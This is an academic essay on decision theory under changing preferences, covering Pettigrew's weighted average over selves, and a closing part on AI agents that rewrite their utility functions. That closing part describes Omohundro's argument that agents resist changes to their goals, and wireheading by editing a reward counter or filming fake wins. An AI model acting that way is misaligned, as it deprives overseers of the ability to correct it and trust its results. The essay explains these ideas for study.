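In Dietrich and List's own model, a person attends to only some of the properties of her options. The set of properties that motivate her at a given time is her motivational state, M. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties and does not change. Her preferences follow from the two together:

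she weakly prefers x to y in state M if and only if the properties in M that x has rank at least as high as the properties in M that y has.

Suppose she can choose between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a plain, healthy one. Her weighing relation ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither.

| What motivates her | What counts about the sweet cake | What counts about the plain cake | She prefers |
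|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | Sweet | Nothing | The sweet cake |
| Sweetness and health | Sweet | Healthy | The plain cake |
| Health | Nothing | Healthy | The plain cake |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing | Neither |

Suppose a woman is choosing between a sweet cake and a healthy one. At first only sweetness motivates her, so she prefers the sweet cake. After an attack of gallstones, health starts to matter to her too, and she now prefers the healthy one. She may have known all along which cake was healthy.

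Dietrich and List prove that the model fits exactly those patterns of changing preferences that satisfy two axioms. They assume that whenever two motivational states are possible, so is the state containing only the properties the two share. The first axiom is that a person is indifferent between options with the same motivating properties. The second is that when new properties start to motivate her, her preference between two options stays the same if neither has any of those properties. For example, if she starts to care whether food is organic, she should rank two non-organic cakes as she did before.

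To predict what someone will choose, we also need a theory of which situations make which properties matter. Without one, we could explain any reversal by inventing a property that had just become important, much as unrestricted redescription can protect the axioms from any counterexample. But even partial hypotheses have testable consequences. For example, if at most three properties can motivate a person at once, there are at most 2³ = 8 combinations, so she can sort her options into no more than eight levels of preference.

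Even in this model, the weighing relation stays fixed, and Dietrich and List point out that we could treat it as a stable preference over options as the person perceives them. The gallstones would then have changed how she sees the cakes, but not her preferences between cakes as she perceives them. They think psychology may have to decide between the two interpretations.

Some changes of taste do not fit either interpretation. Suppose a man's weighing relation ranks "sweet" below having no motivating property. Whether or not sweetness motivates him, he will never prefer a sweet, unhealthy cake to a plain, unhealthy one. If he develops a sweet tooth, his weighing relation must have changed, and the model does not describe how that could happen. The model also leaves out uncertainty. It shows how a ranking can be reversed but does not supply the utilities needed to compare a risky option with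 a safe one.

### Experiences that cannot be valued in advance

A person can use a fixed utility function over detailed outcomes only if she can tell how much those outcomes are worth to her. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that she cannot tell this for some of the most important choices in life. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if the only way to learn what it is like is to have it. Tasting durian for the first time is a minor example. A personally transformative experience changes something central to who a person is, such as her values. Having a child can be transformative in both ways.

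Most people would decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that a choice made this way is not rational, whichever option the person chooses. Before she becomes a parent, she does not know what it would be like for her, so she cannot tell how much she would value it and has no utility to put into the calculation. The argument does not apply to someone who decides on other grounds, such as wanting an heir. It also assumes a realist view of utility, although Paul has suggested that constructivists face a similar problem, because uninformed preferences may be no better than uninformed utilities.

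Several philosophers responded that people know more than Paul allows. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) argues that new experiences resemble familiar ones, so we often know enough about them to assign probabilities to how desirable they would be. Sharadin (2015) likewise thinks that reasonable expectations about parenthood are enough to make the ordinary way of deciding rational.

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, accepts that the utility is unknown and treats it as one more uncertain fact about the world. He imagines betting on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, he wins toast with Vegemite, which he has never tasted, and if it lands tails, he loses £1. He cannot assign a utility to "heads, and I eat the toast", but he can divide heads into several states according to how much he would value eating the toast. Each new outcome's description then includes its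 utility, so he only needs to estimate how probable each one is, which he can do without knowing what Vegemite tastes like.

In his book, Pettigrew applies the method to adopting a child. He supposes that 30% of parents assign parenthood a utility of −12, 60% a utility of 3 and 10% a utility of 10. If he has no other evidence and is sure that his application would succeed, adopting has an expected utility of

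0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8.

If remaining childless has a utility of 0 on the same scale, he should not adopt.

Paul accepts that a person could do this calculation but thinks relying on it would make the choice inauthentic. The probabilities come from other people's reports, so the person would no longer be deciding from her own point of view. Paul compares her to someone who follows moral rules she has not made her own, and warns of a future "determined by Big Data or Big Morality".

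Pettigrew replies that he would consult the survey to find out about himself. If he learned that the parents in it had drastically different values from his in every other area of life, he would stop relying on their answers. Someone who simply deferred to the majority would have no reason to do that. This answers the charge of deference well, at least when the only problem is ignorance. If having a child would also change his values, he can learn from the survey how much he would value parenthood as a parent, but he still has to decide how much weight to give those future values now.

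Pettigrew also discusses a different objection from the philosopher Sarah Moss, who holds that rational decisions require probabilities that amount to knowledge, and that general statistics usually don't provide these. Pettigrew belongs to many groups besides "parents", and he cannot rule out that the figures differ for some of them. Suppose that among people like him only 15% valued parenthood at −12, while 75% valued it at 3. The expected utility of adopting would then be 1.45, and he should go ahead. But the same difficulty affects people who take up exercise because of statistics about other people's health, and few would call them irrational. Expected utility theory requires only that a person have probabilities, so Moss's condition is an addition to it.

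### When the risk is part of the value

In using the figures −12, 3 and 10, Pettigrew assumes that a person can measure the value of a transformation on the same scale as her other utilities. He gets this scale from von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which measures the utility of an outcome by the gamble she would accept in place of having it for certain. He concedes that willingness to take risks does not always reflect strength of desire, but thinks it usually does.

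Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, argues that the method fails when risk is part of what makes an experience valuable. Everest climbers do not want to be injured, but the climb would mean less to them without the danger. Randell thinks many transformations are similar. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as some of her colleagues and caring more about their approval than about her students. She does not want this to happen, but she may take pride in having faced the risk and still helped her students.

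The method measures the value of reaching the summit by how the climber would compare a lottery with reaching it for certain. If it is certain because the climb is safe, she is evaluating a different experience. We could describe the outcome as "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb", but Randell objects that guaranteeing her success still removes the real possibility of failure. Randell also thinks this description hides risk in the outcome, so it only appears to respect the theory's assumption that a chance is worth no more than the good it might bring. Pettigrew has suggested attaching utility to the act and the outcome together, so that the riskiness of the act is part of what she evaluates. Randell regards this as a similar move.

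Asking people who have been through the experience does not solve the problem, because they also need a way to assign its value a number. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory gives people's attitudes to risk a separate role in the calculation. But Randell doubts that it would help, because it still measures the value of an outcome apart from its risks.

Randell admits that some transformations involve little risk, such as marrying a partner of many years. The objection is also strongest against methods that require a certain outcome. The guaranteed but dangerous ascent resembles Savage's constant acts, which could yield a good omelette from a rotten egg. Gaifman and Liu value the omelette using an act that yields it in only some states. A similar method could give the summit a utility while leaving the climber a real chance of failing. But it would replace the ordinary consequences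 of failure with a standard bad outcome, and so change the risk she was taking. The resulting utility would also hold only for that level of danger, because a climber who cares about risk may value the same summit differently on a safer route.

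## Which preferences should decide when a choice changes them

Expected utility theory averages a single utility function over the possible outcomes of a choice. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child may have two utility functions to choose from, his present one and the one he would have as a parent, and the second will exist only if he adopts.

Pettigrew states the problem formally by including the agent's changing values in the states. A state s consists of a possible world w, which covers what happens outside her, and the utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ that she holds at successive times in that state. The outcome of doing a in world w then has n utilities,

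U₁(a & w), …, Uₙ(a & w),

where the usual calculation has room for one. Pettigrew calls these her local utilities and asks how they should determine the utility she uses to make decisions.

Aneri, who is choosing between the police and conservation work, might have these local utilities:

| | Police work | Conservation work |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri later, if she joins the police | 10 | 1 |
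| Aneri later, if she chooses conservation | 3 | 5 |

Aneri is certain to get whichever job she chooses, so probabilities make no difference. She should choose conservation according to her present utilities, but she should join the police according to the utilities she would have as a police officer. She cannot settle the matter by asking what she will think later, because her choice determines what she will value later, and she would approve of whichever choice she had made.

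Sarah Moss suggested to Pettigrew that there is no problem here, because Aneri's present preferences already include however much weight she wants to give her later values. Pettigrew agrees that this is right for constructivists, who take utilities only to summarise preferences. On the realist reading, Aneri has not yet formed an overall preference between the jobs. She is still trying to work out how much her later values should count, so telling her that her choice will reveal the answer does not help.

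### Being glad or sorry afterwards

Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, will regret her choice whatever she does. She has been planning a novel for five years. It would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them so much that the novel would fall short, and she would wish she had never started. If she does not write it, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had written it. The philosopher Krister Bykvist described a similar case, in which someone must decide whether to marry and knows that she will come to prefer whichever option she rejects.

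Pettigrew gives no numbers for Cheragh, but suppose her utilities are these:

| | Writing the novel | Not writing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheragh now | 10 | 4 |
| Cheragh later, if she writes it | 3 | 5 |
| Cheragh later, if she does not | 10 | 4 |

Pettigrew argues that when a woman is deciding whether to write a novel, her future regret is irrelevant. She would feel regret by comparing the life she has with one she does not have, but to decide, she needs to compare how she would value each life while living it. Suppose writing the novel is worth 10 to her now and would be worth 3 later, while not writing it is worth 4 at both times. If she counts her present and later selves equally, writing averages 6.5 and not writing averages 4, so she should write. If she would later be so ashamed of the novel that she valued writing it at −4, writing would average 3 and she should not write. She would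 regret either choice in both versions.

A case about taste makes this easier to accept. One pill makes people love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes them hate lemon sorbet, and hate dark chocolate ice cream slightly less. A cafeteria offers the first pill followed by lemon sorbet, or the second followed by chocolate. Diners will prefer chocolate to lemon after either pill, but the first menu is obviously better because they will love the dessert they get.

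Expecting to be glad of a choice afterwards is no better a guide. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that will clear up within three months. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits, she will have a different child, without that risk. She will love whichever child she has and be glad she had that one, but Pettigrew argues that this doesn't make conceiving now just as good a choice. Her later selves would be equally content either way, so her present preference for the healthier child decides the matter, and she should wait.

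In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) takes up a related worry from Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Suppose a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man to adopt a child he does not want. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad. The government still seems to have violated his autonomy. His approval is weak evidence that it treated him well, since he approves only because it succeeded.

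### Predicting one's own later choices

Aneri makes only one choice, but in other cases a person's later self also makes choices and can undo her earlier plan. Pettigrew illustrates this with a decision tree. At 1.00, someone who has been working all morning can log on to social media or keep away. If she logs on, she can log off at 1.05 or stay until 1.30. Her preferences change while she is logged on and then change back.

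| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 1.00 | Five minutes | None | Thirty minutes |
| At 1.05, if logged on | Thirty minutes | Five minutes | None |
| After 1.30 | Five minutes | None | Thirty minutes |

A naive chooser picks the plan she now likes best and assumes she will carry it out. She logs on planning to stay for five minutes, but changes her mind at 1.05 and stays for thirty, the outcome she originally wanted least.

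A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do at 1.05 and takes that prediction as given when deciding whether to log on. She expects that logging on would lead to thirty minutes online, and she would rather spend none, so she does not log on. The university applicant who did not apply because she expected to turn down an offer reasoned in the same way.

A resolute chooser plans to log on and then log off at 1.05, and she follows the plan even though by then she would rather stay. She is the only one of the three who gets her five minutes. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this kind of choice in 1990.

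Sophisticated choice avoids the worst result but gives up the best one, even though only the agent's own later preference would keep her from logging off. She can sometimes solve this problem by committing herself in advance. If an app would cut her off after five minutes, she should install it as long as those five minutes are worth more to her than the app costs.

Resolute choice gets the best result without giving anything up, but Pettigrew objects that it gives old preferences too much power, because someone who adopted a plan for her whole life at twenty could never rationally act on a preference she formed later. The philosopher David Gauthier's version requires people to keep to a plan only if they consider it best at every time it covers. This avoids the objection but does not help with the lunch break, because no plan for it is best at both 1.00 and 1.05.

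At 1.00, all three choosers rank the results by the preferences they have at that time. This seems reasonable for a temptation that lasts half an hour, and some philosophers would add that the urge to stay online does not belong to her true self. It is less reasonable for Aneri, because her new values would last for years and she would stand by them. She could predict exactly how she would feel and act as a police officer and still not know whether this counted in favour of joining.

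### Choosing one set of values to decide

The simplest answer is that Aneri should use her present utilities and choose conservation. These are the values she is committed to, and ignoring them would mean acting for the sake of things she does not care about. The paperclip machine that resists changes to its goal applies the same rule. But Pettigrew thinks this rule traps people in their current values, which they could abandon only when doing so served those same values. Suppose a man prefers seeing his friends and volunteering at a club for disabled adults to raising a child. If he goes by present utilities alone, the fact that he would come to love a child more than these things gives him no reason to adopt one. Using only a later self's utilities has the opposite fault, because his present attachments would then count for nothing.

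Another approach, close to one the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed, is to ask which values a person would like to have. Giang values seriousness in everything and sees no point in frivolity, but he wishes he were a little more like his friend Gail, who enjoys both. If he spends more time with her, his tastes will move towards hers. His second-order utility, which is his utility for having a given set of values, is higher for values slightly closer to Gail's. This gives him a reason to see more of her, and Pettigrew agrees that he should.

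This works for Giang because his second-order utility stays the same while his tastes change. Aneri may now be content to value self-direction as much as she does, but if she becomes a police officer, she may be just as content to value it less. She would then have to choose between two second-order utilities, and appealing to third-order utilities could raise the same problem.

Pettigrew also sees no reason why second-order utilities should take priority. If someone believes that it is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C, she can restore consistency by changing either opinion. Similarly, someone who enjoys reality television but wishes he preferred Handel could try to change his preference or give up the wish.

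The third answer is that there is one correct utility function and that people's values are their best estimates of it. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood defends a view of this kind. If O₁, O₂ and so on are the functions that might be correct, the utility a person gives to an outcome x is

U(x) = p(O₁ is correct) · O₁(x) + p(O₂ is correct) · O₂(x) + …

A change in values is then a change of opinion, and the problem becomes what to believe. Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is twenty and considering joining the army. She thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, so its utility for her is 5. She knows that by thirty she will be 90% confident of one of these figures, but has no idea which. Soldiering will then have a utility of either 8.2 or 1.8. These also average 5, so it makes no difference whether she uses her present utility or the average of her possible later ones.

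People do not always expect their later opinions to average out in this way, and they do not always have to. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be sure he is floating in outer space, but this is no reason to believe it now. In other cases the later opinion is reasonable. Franklin would rather leave part of his pension to health charities than to educational ones, but he expects to prefer the educational ones by the time he retires, and he considers both preferences reasonable. On the one-true-utility view, he should treat his later opinion as evidence, revise his present opinion as far as that evidence warrants, and act on the result.

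Pettigrew thinks this would solve the problem if there were a single correct utility function, but he doubts there is one. Most people accept that the end of the world would be objectively worse than a scratched finger. But the solution also needs an objective fact about whether conformity is better than self-direction, or particle physics better than playing in a band, and exactly how much better.

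### Averaging over one's past, present and future

Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person's successive selves as a group on whose behalf the present self decides. The value of an act a is

V(a) = Σ p(s given a) · [α₁ · U₁(a & w) + … + αₙ · Uₙ(a & w)].

The sum runs over the states s. Each state has its own world w, utility functions U and weights α, which are never negative and add up to 1. For each state, the agent uses these weights to average the values that her selves in that state put on what happens there. She then averages across states, using her current probabilities.

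Pettigrew uses the present self's probabilities because all of a person's selves want to believe the truth. A later self cannot complain if the present one uses her best current estimate, including anything she can learn from what she expects to believe later. But if the present self considered only her own values, the other selves could complain that she had left theirs out.

Suppose Aneri ignores her past and gives a weight of α to her later self. Police work is then worth 3(1 − α) + 10α, and conservation is worth 5 whatever the weights. She should join the police if α is greater than 2/7. If police work had a utility of 6 for her later self instead of 10, only slightly more than conservation has for her now, α would have to be greater than 2/3. The weighted average thus allows people to change their values deliberately without requiring it whenever the new values would be easier to satisfy.

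The proposal averages utilities rather than rankings because rankings leave out how strongly each self prefers one option to another. Suppose one person's three selves value option A at 10, 4 and 7, and option B at 1, 5 and 3. Another person's three selves value A at 5, 1 and 6, and B at 4, 10 and 4. In both people, the first and third selves prefer A and the second prefers B, so any method that used only rankings would have to treat the two people alike. But A has the higher average in the first person (7 against 3), and B has the higher average in the second (6 against 4).

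The main difficulty now is choosing the weights. Equal weights can imply that people should give in to bad circumstances, even though they seem fair. Imagine an activist whose past and present selves both value the oppressive society she lives in at 2 and the freer one she could help bring about at 4. If she works for change, her values will stay the same and the average across her past, present and future selves will be 4. If she could instead train herself to value the oppressive society at more than 8, the average would be higher, so equal weights imply that she ought to do that. Pettigrew calls this conclusion monstrous.

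Pettigrew avoids this by drawing on Derek Parfit, who argued that what often matters in ethics is how closely two selves are connected by memories, beliefs and character, rather than whether they are strictly the same person. In one of Parfit's stories, a young Russian socialist signs a document that will give the peasants the land he is due to inherit. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the older man is too different from the younger one to release her from a promise she made to him. Pettigrew concludes that a person may reasonably give less weight to selves whose values are far from her present ones. A past self can also deserve some weight if the present one benefits from its sacrifices.

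Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that these are only suggestions, since rationality on this theory requires only that the weights add up to 1. Fernando, a character in the book, can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to effective charities, but by the time he retires he will want to spend that money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should commit himself, because his present values are closer to him than his later ones. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will later want to give to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits now. Burri thinks it is at least as reasonable for her to give more weight to her later, morally better values.

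The formula can accommodate this, since it lets Fernanda weight her selves by moral quality. But it could accommodate almost any other decision equally well, so it does little to help her decide. Burri still recommends the book and doubts that any work of decision theory could do much better.

### Measuring two selves on one scale

The weighted average makes sense only if the utilities of different selves are on the same scale. Preferences alone do not provide that scale, as with the university applicant's utilities in different years, so they do not establish that Aneri's present utility of 3 for police work is less than a later self's 10.

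Economists face the same problem when they compare different people, and Pettigrew tries out several of their solutions. One, from John Harsanyi, is to imagine being each person in turn and ask which position we would prefer. Aneri could try this with her later selves. But if Paul is right that nobody can know in advance what a transformative experience is like, the method fails for choices that involve such experiences, which is where people most need it.

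Another proposal is to give everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. But then a person could raise the utility of eating ice cream just by imagining a worse form of torture. The new torture would score 0, and every outcome between it and the best would score higher than before.

A third approach is to look for things that a person values equally before and after her values change. Aneri will presumably like chocolate ice cream just as much after joining the police. But a complete outcome includes her job as well as her dessert, and she will value every outcome in which she is a police officer more than she did before. At most, the difference in value between two outcomes that differ only in whether she has chocolate or vanilla will stay the same. This gives her utilities before and after joining a common unit, but not a common zero point.

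Aneri's options lead to different later selves, so comparing them requires a common zero as well as a common unit. A common unit is enough when the options affect a fixed group of people, because moving one person's zero raises or lowers every option equally. But suppose we subtract 5 from every utility of the police officer Aneri might become. The officer's utilities of 10 for police work and 1 for conservation become 5 and −4, and she still prefers police work by the same margin. With equal weights for Aneri's present and later selves, however, police work falls from 6.5 to 4 while conservation stays at 5, so the recommendation changes from police work to conservation.

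Pettigrew's solution is to compare changes in value with differences in value. A police officer might judge that she values the job more than she used to, and that the increase equals the difference in value she used to see between two other outcomes. Two independent judgements like this would fix both the zero and the unit. They require a good memory of what she used to care about, and her later self is best placed to make them. Aneri has to decide before that self exists, so she would have to rely on other police officers' reports of how their own values changed.

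### How finely to describe the outcomes

Even with a common scale, the average can depend on how much detail the outcomes include. Pettigrew adapts a result about groups by the philosopher Matthias Hild. Maura and Noni can stay at home, which each values at 0, or see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would value the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75% confident that the film is the biography. Noni's utilities are reversed, and she is 75% confident that it is the drama. Seeing the film is therefore worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 to each of them. If we average their utilities for "seeing *Washington*", the result is 1 and they should go. If we first average their utilities for each kind of film, the result is −1 either way and they should stay at home. The arithmetic is the same if Maura and Noni are one person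 at two ages.

Weights that vary with the outcome can cause the same instability, even when the selves agree about the probabilities. Suppose the police are equally likely to give Aneri a desk job or put her on patrol, and she values both at 3 now. She would come to value a desk job at 5 and patrol work at 15. Patrol work would change her more, so she gives her later self a weight of 0.5 after a desk job and 0.1 after patrol. The desk job is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4, and patrol work is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.2, so joining the police is worth 4.1. If she treats police work as a single outcome, with the average later utility of 10 and the average weight of 0.3, it is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1. Conservation is worth 5, so she chooses it if she separates the two postings and joins the police if she doesn't.

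Pettigrew responds that one level of description should take priority, the one detailed enough to settle everything that any of the person's past, present or possible future selves cares about. Further detail would not change any of those selves' utilities. At that level, Maura and Noni should stay at home and Aneri should choose conservation, assuming nothing else about the film or the postings matters to anyone. Savage doubted that anyone could describe outcomes so fully, and Aneri would also have to anticipate distinctions that matter only to her possible future selves.

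### Paying to change one's mind

People whose preferences change can lose money in a predictable way. Suppose a friend has spare tickets for two musicals, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning, a woman prefers *Hamilton* and pays a little to get that ticket instead of the other, which is free. By the afternoon she prefers *In the Heights* and pays again to switch, so she has paid twice and ends up with the ticket she could have had for free.

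In 2018, the philosopher Arif Ahmed used this kind of loss to argue against Parfit, who thought it reasonable to care less about distant future selves because we are less closely connected to them. Many of our present memories fade within an hour, but hardly any of those that last a year fade in the hour after that. Someone who followed Parfit might therefore be willing to wait an extra hour for more chocolate next year, but change her mind when the time came. The economist Robert Strotz had shown in 1955 that such reversals can leave people worse off than if they had stuck to one choice.

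Pettigrew's theory has the same consequence. If Aneri always gives most weight to her present self, the weights shift as she gets older. During her first week of training, she would pay for a future posting with some independence. Years later, she would pay to exchange it for one without any. Equal weights that never changed would prevent this, but they would bring back the objection about the activist and bind her to the wishes of distant selves she has little in common with.

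Pettigrew prefers to deny that being open to exploitation makes a person irrational. The woman may never meet anyone who offers her the two tickets in this way, and no other set of preferences would serve her better in every situation. If she had preferred *In the Heights* all day, she would have avoided the loss. But if the morning's offer had been the only one, she would have chosen the musical that her actual morning preferences ranked lower.

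He contrasts this with incoherent beliefs, which can also lead people into bets that are certain to lose. For any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that does better on average over all the bets a person might face, however the world turns out. The proof scores bets with one fixed utility function, which isn't available when a person's utilities change.

Sophisticated choice also offers some protection. If the woman knows in the morning that she will change her mind and that her friend will let her switch, she can see that paying for *Hamilton* would gain her nothing, so she will take the free ticket. She loses money only if the change or the second offer surprises her.

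None of this determines how much weight Aneri should give the police officer she might become. If she gives that self a weight of 0.1, police work is worth 3.7 and she should choose conservation. If she gives it 0.5, police work is worth 6.5 and she should join the police. Either way, her ranking is coherent when she chooses and satisfies the axioms of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern equally well. She can use expected utility theory to work out which job is better once she has settled on a utility function. On the realist reading, she has to choose that function before she calculates, by deciding what she owes to people she used to be or might become.

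## Agents that can rewrite their own utility function

Aneri's values would change as a side effect of her job. An artificial agent with access to its own code could change its utility function by writing a new one. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would avoid doing this and would also protect their utility functions from changes by others. He explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that an agent's utility function affects everything it does later. If an agent that loves books came to want to burn them, it would work against its original goal from then on. An agent that can foresee this will keep the goal it has. For the same reason, according to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist a change that made it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

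This argument, like the one about the paperclip machine, assumes that the agent judges future events by its present utility function. Omohundro makes the assumption in passing when he calls a change of goals bad from the system's "current perspective". He also says that the best way to maximise your utility is to maximise your utility and not some other utility, which is a truism only if "your utility" means your present one. Aneri had to decide whether to accept the assumption, but whether it holds for a machine depends on how the designers wrote the part of the program that evaluates plans.

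### Three ways to score the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three ways of writing it. In their model, an agent and its environment take turns. At each step t the agent acts and then receives a percept, which is whatever the environment sends back. Its action has two parts,

aₜ = (wₜ, uₜ₊₁),

where wₜ is what it does in the world and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function it will have at the next step. Choosing uₜ₊₁ = uₜ leaves its utility function unchanged. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, based on the history up to that point. The value of a plan is the expected sum of these scores, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a number below 1.

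When an agent changes its utility function, it also changes its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. The three kinds of agent differ in which utility function they use to assign scores and in whether they foresee the change of policy.

| Agent | Utility function that scores a step | Policy it expects to follow later |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have just after that step | Its present policy |
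| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy |
| Realistic | Its present one | Whichever policy it will then have |

Suppose a robot is about to play two games of chess. Its utility function gives 1 to a win and 0 to anything else. It has a 0.8 chance of winning a game if it tries, and it loses if it idles. It will try in the first game, but during that game it can replace its utility function with one that gives 1 to everything. It would then have no reason to try in the second game, and we assume it would idle. If we ignore discounting, the three kinds of robot value the options as follows.

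| Robot | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 |

The hedonistic robot replaces its utility function because the new one assigns maximum utility to both games. The ignorant robot is indifferent because it expects to try to win the second game whichever function it installs. Only the realistic robot recognizes that it would give up a good chance of winning by replacing its function, so it keeps the one it has.

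### What Everitt and colleagues prove

The three theorems generalise this example to agents that can install any utility function at any step. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate this power, because if an agent that could make any change would make only harmless ones, so would an agent with fewer opportunities.

A hedonistic agent can do no better than always installing the utility function that gives 1 to everything. Each step scores at most 1, so a future is worth at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. This policy reaches that maximum whatever happens in the world. A hedonistic agent that correctly predicted its later behaviour would follow this policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, such an agent would afterwards care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores.

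An ignorant agent assigns equal value to any two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent at some step. It predicts the same later actions under both, so it expects the same percepts, and its present utility function scores them equally. It therefore has no reason either to modify itself or to avoid damaging its own circuits.

According to the theorem about realistic agents, if the first policy is optimal by the original utility function, u₁, then every later policy also chooses optimally by u₁. The proof is by induction. Suppose the policy at some step is optimal but installs a successor that would choose suboptimally after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so taking the same action and reinstalling the first policy, which chooses optimally after every percept, would have given higher expected utility. The policy's choice was therefore not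 optimal, which is a contradiction.

This still allows harmless changes. The agent may rewrite itself to run faster, or install a successor that would behave badly only in situations its own choices never lead to. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications, but this is also true for ignorant agents, which may pick a different optimal policy.

Realistic agents maximise expected u₁, so Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that they do well by u₁. The theorem shows that Omohundro's argument works when the agent foresees the effects of a modification and scores them by its present utility function. It doesn't show that a rational agent must score them that way. A hedonistic agent also has a constant aim, which is to get high scores from whatever utility function it has at the time. Pettigrew rejected a similar view for Aneri, and his weighted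 average over selves lies between the hedonistic and realistic rules.

### When the modification itself matters

The theorems rely on an assumption called modification independence. A full history records what the agent did, what it perceived and which utility functions it installed. Everitt and colleagues assume that the choice of installed functions doesn't directly affect utility or the percepts the agent expects, so every utility function gives the same score to two histories that differ only in their modifications. The designers then don't have to penalise self-modification, which would be hard to do without also penalising useful changes such as faster code.

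Some utility functions violate this assumption. Omohundro imagines an agent whose utility is the length of time its stored utility function equals zero. By its present standards, it does best by overwriting that function with zero. Giang, who wished he were a little less serious, is a more ordinary case because he cares which tastes he has. A realistic agent with a wish like his would modify itself because it judges the future by its present utility function. Its future utility function is part of the outcome, much as the menu was for the polite guest.

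The assumption about percepts fails when others can see the modification and respond to it. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with an example about deterrence. Suppose a rival's attack would lower an agent's utility by 10, and retaliating would lower it by another 5. The rival knows the agent would not retaliate, so it will attack. If the agent visibly rewrites its utility function to value revenge, the chance of an attack falls to 5%. Its expected loss, by its original utility function, falls from 10 to 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. The agent should therefore make itself value revenge, even though this might lead it to retaliate at a loss.

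Other people can also pay an agent to change its utility function, or threaten it with something worse if it refuses. *Rational agents have universal drives* describes a very poor system that accepts money to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Omohundro regards such cases as rare. They may be less rare among machines that can inspect one another's code, since a machine's promise to keep a new goal is easier to believe if others can read its code.

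### Rewards, observations and models of the world

An agent that keeps its utility function may still defeat the function's purpose. Many AI systems learn from rewards, which are numbers the environment sends them, and their utility at each step is the latest reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem does not rule out a chess agent of this kind altering the program that sends the rewards. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and ignored food.

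What an agent chooses to do depends largely on what its utility function takes as input. Suppose a robot has time to win eight games. A counter sends it a reward for each win, and a camera shows it the board. Instead of playing, it could use that time to edit the counter to read 100, or to make a film of 100 wins and play it to the camera.

| What utility depends on | Play chess | Edit the counter | Play the film |
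|---|---|---|---|
| The number on the counter | 8 | 100 | 0 |
| Wins seen through the camera | 8 | 0 | 100 |
| Wins in the robot's model of the world | 8 | 0 | 0 |

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents of the second kind, which he called observation-utility maximisers. A reward maximiser judges a plan by the counter reading it predicts. Dewey's agent predicts what it would do and observe, and applies its present utility function to that prediction. It gains nothing by editing the counter, because its present function assigns no value to a high reading.

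A function that only counted wins on camera would give credit for the wins in the film. The function can also take the agent's actions into account, so the designers could withhold credit for any wins seen after the robot has set up a film, but they would have to foresee every such trick. Hibbard's solution was to calculate utility in two stages. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and seen, and then applies the utility function to the model. A robot that has just made a film knows that no games are taking place, so its model contains no wins.

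Hibbard's utility is still a function of the agent's actions and observations, because the agent learns its model from them. His proposal gives designers a new way to specify the function, but not a new kind of function. It also requires them to describe a win in terms that will match part of a model the agent has not yet learned.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* draws a similar distinction between agents that value states of the environment, as a stamp collector does, and agents that value their observations or their own internal states. Behaviour may not show which kind an agent is. If each state of a simple environment produces a different observation, a utility function over states can always be rewritten as one over observations, and vice versa. The difference appears only when the agent finds a way to make its observations misleading.

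### Learning what to value

Designers who cannot write down what they want might build an agent that finds out. Dewey also described value learners, which have probabilities for several possible utility functions and revise them in the light of what they do and observe. If h is a complete history of actions and observations, the value of an action a is

Σ P(h given a) · [P(U₁ given h) · U₁(h) + P(U₂ given h) · U₂(h) + …],

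where the sum runs over histories. The agent thus scores each future by the probabilities it would assign to the utility functions after that future had happened.

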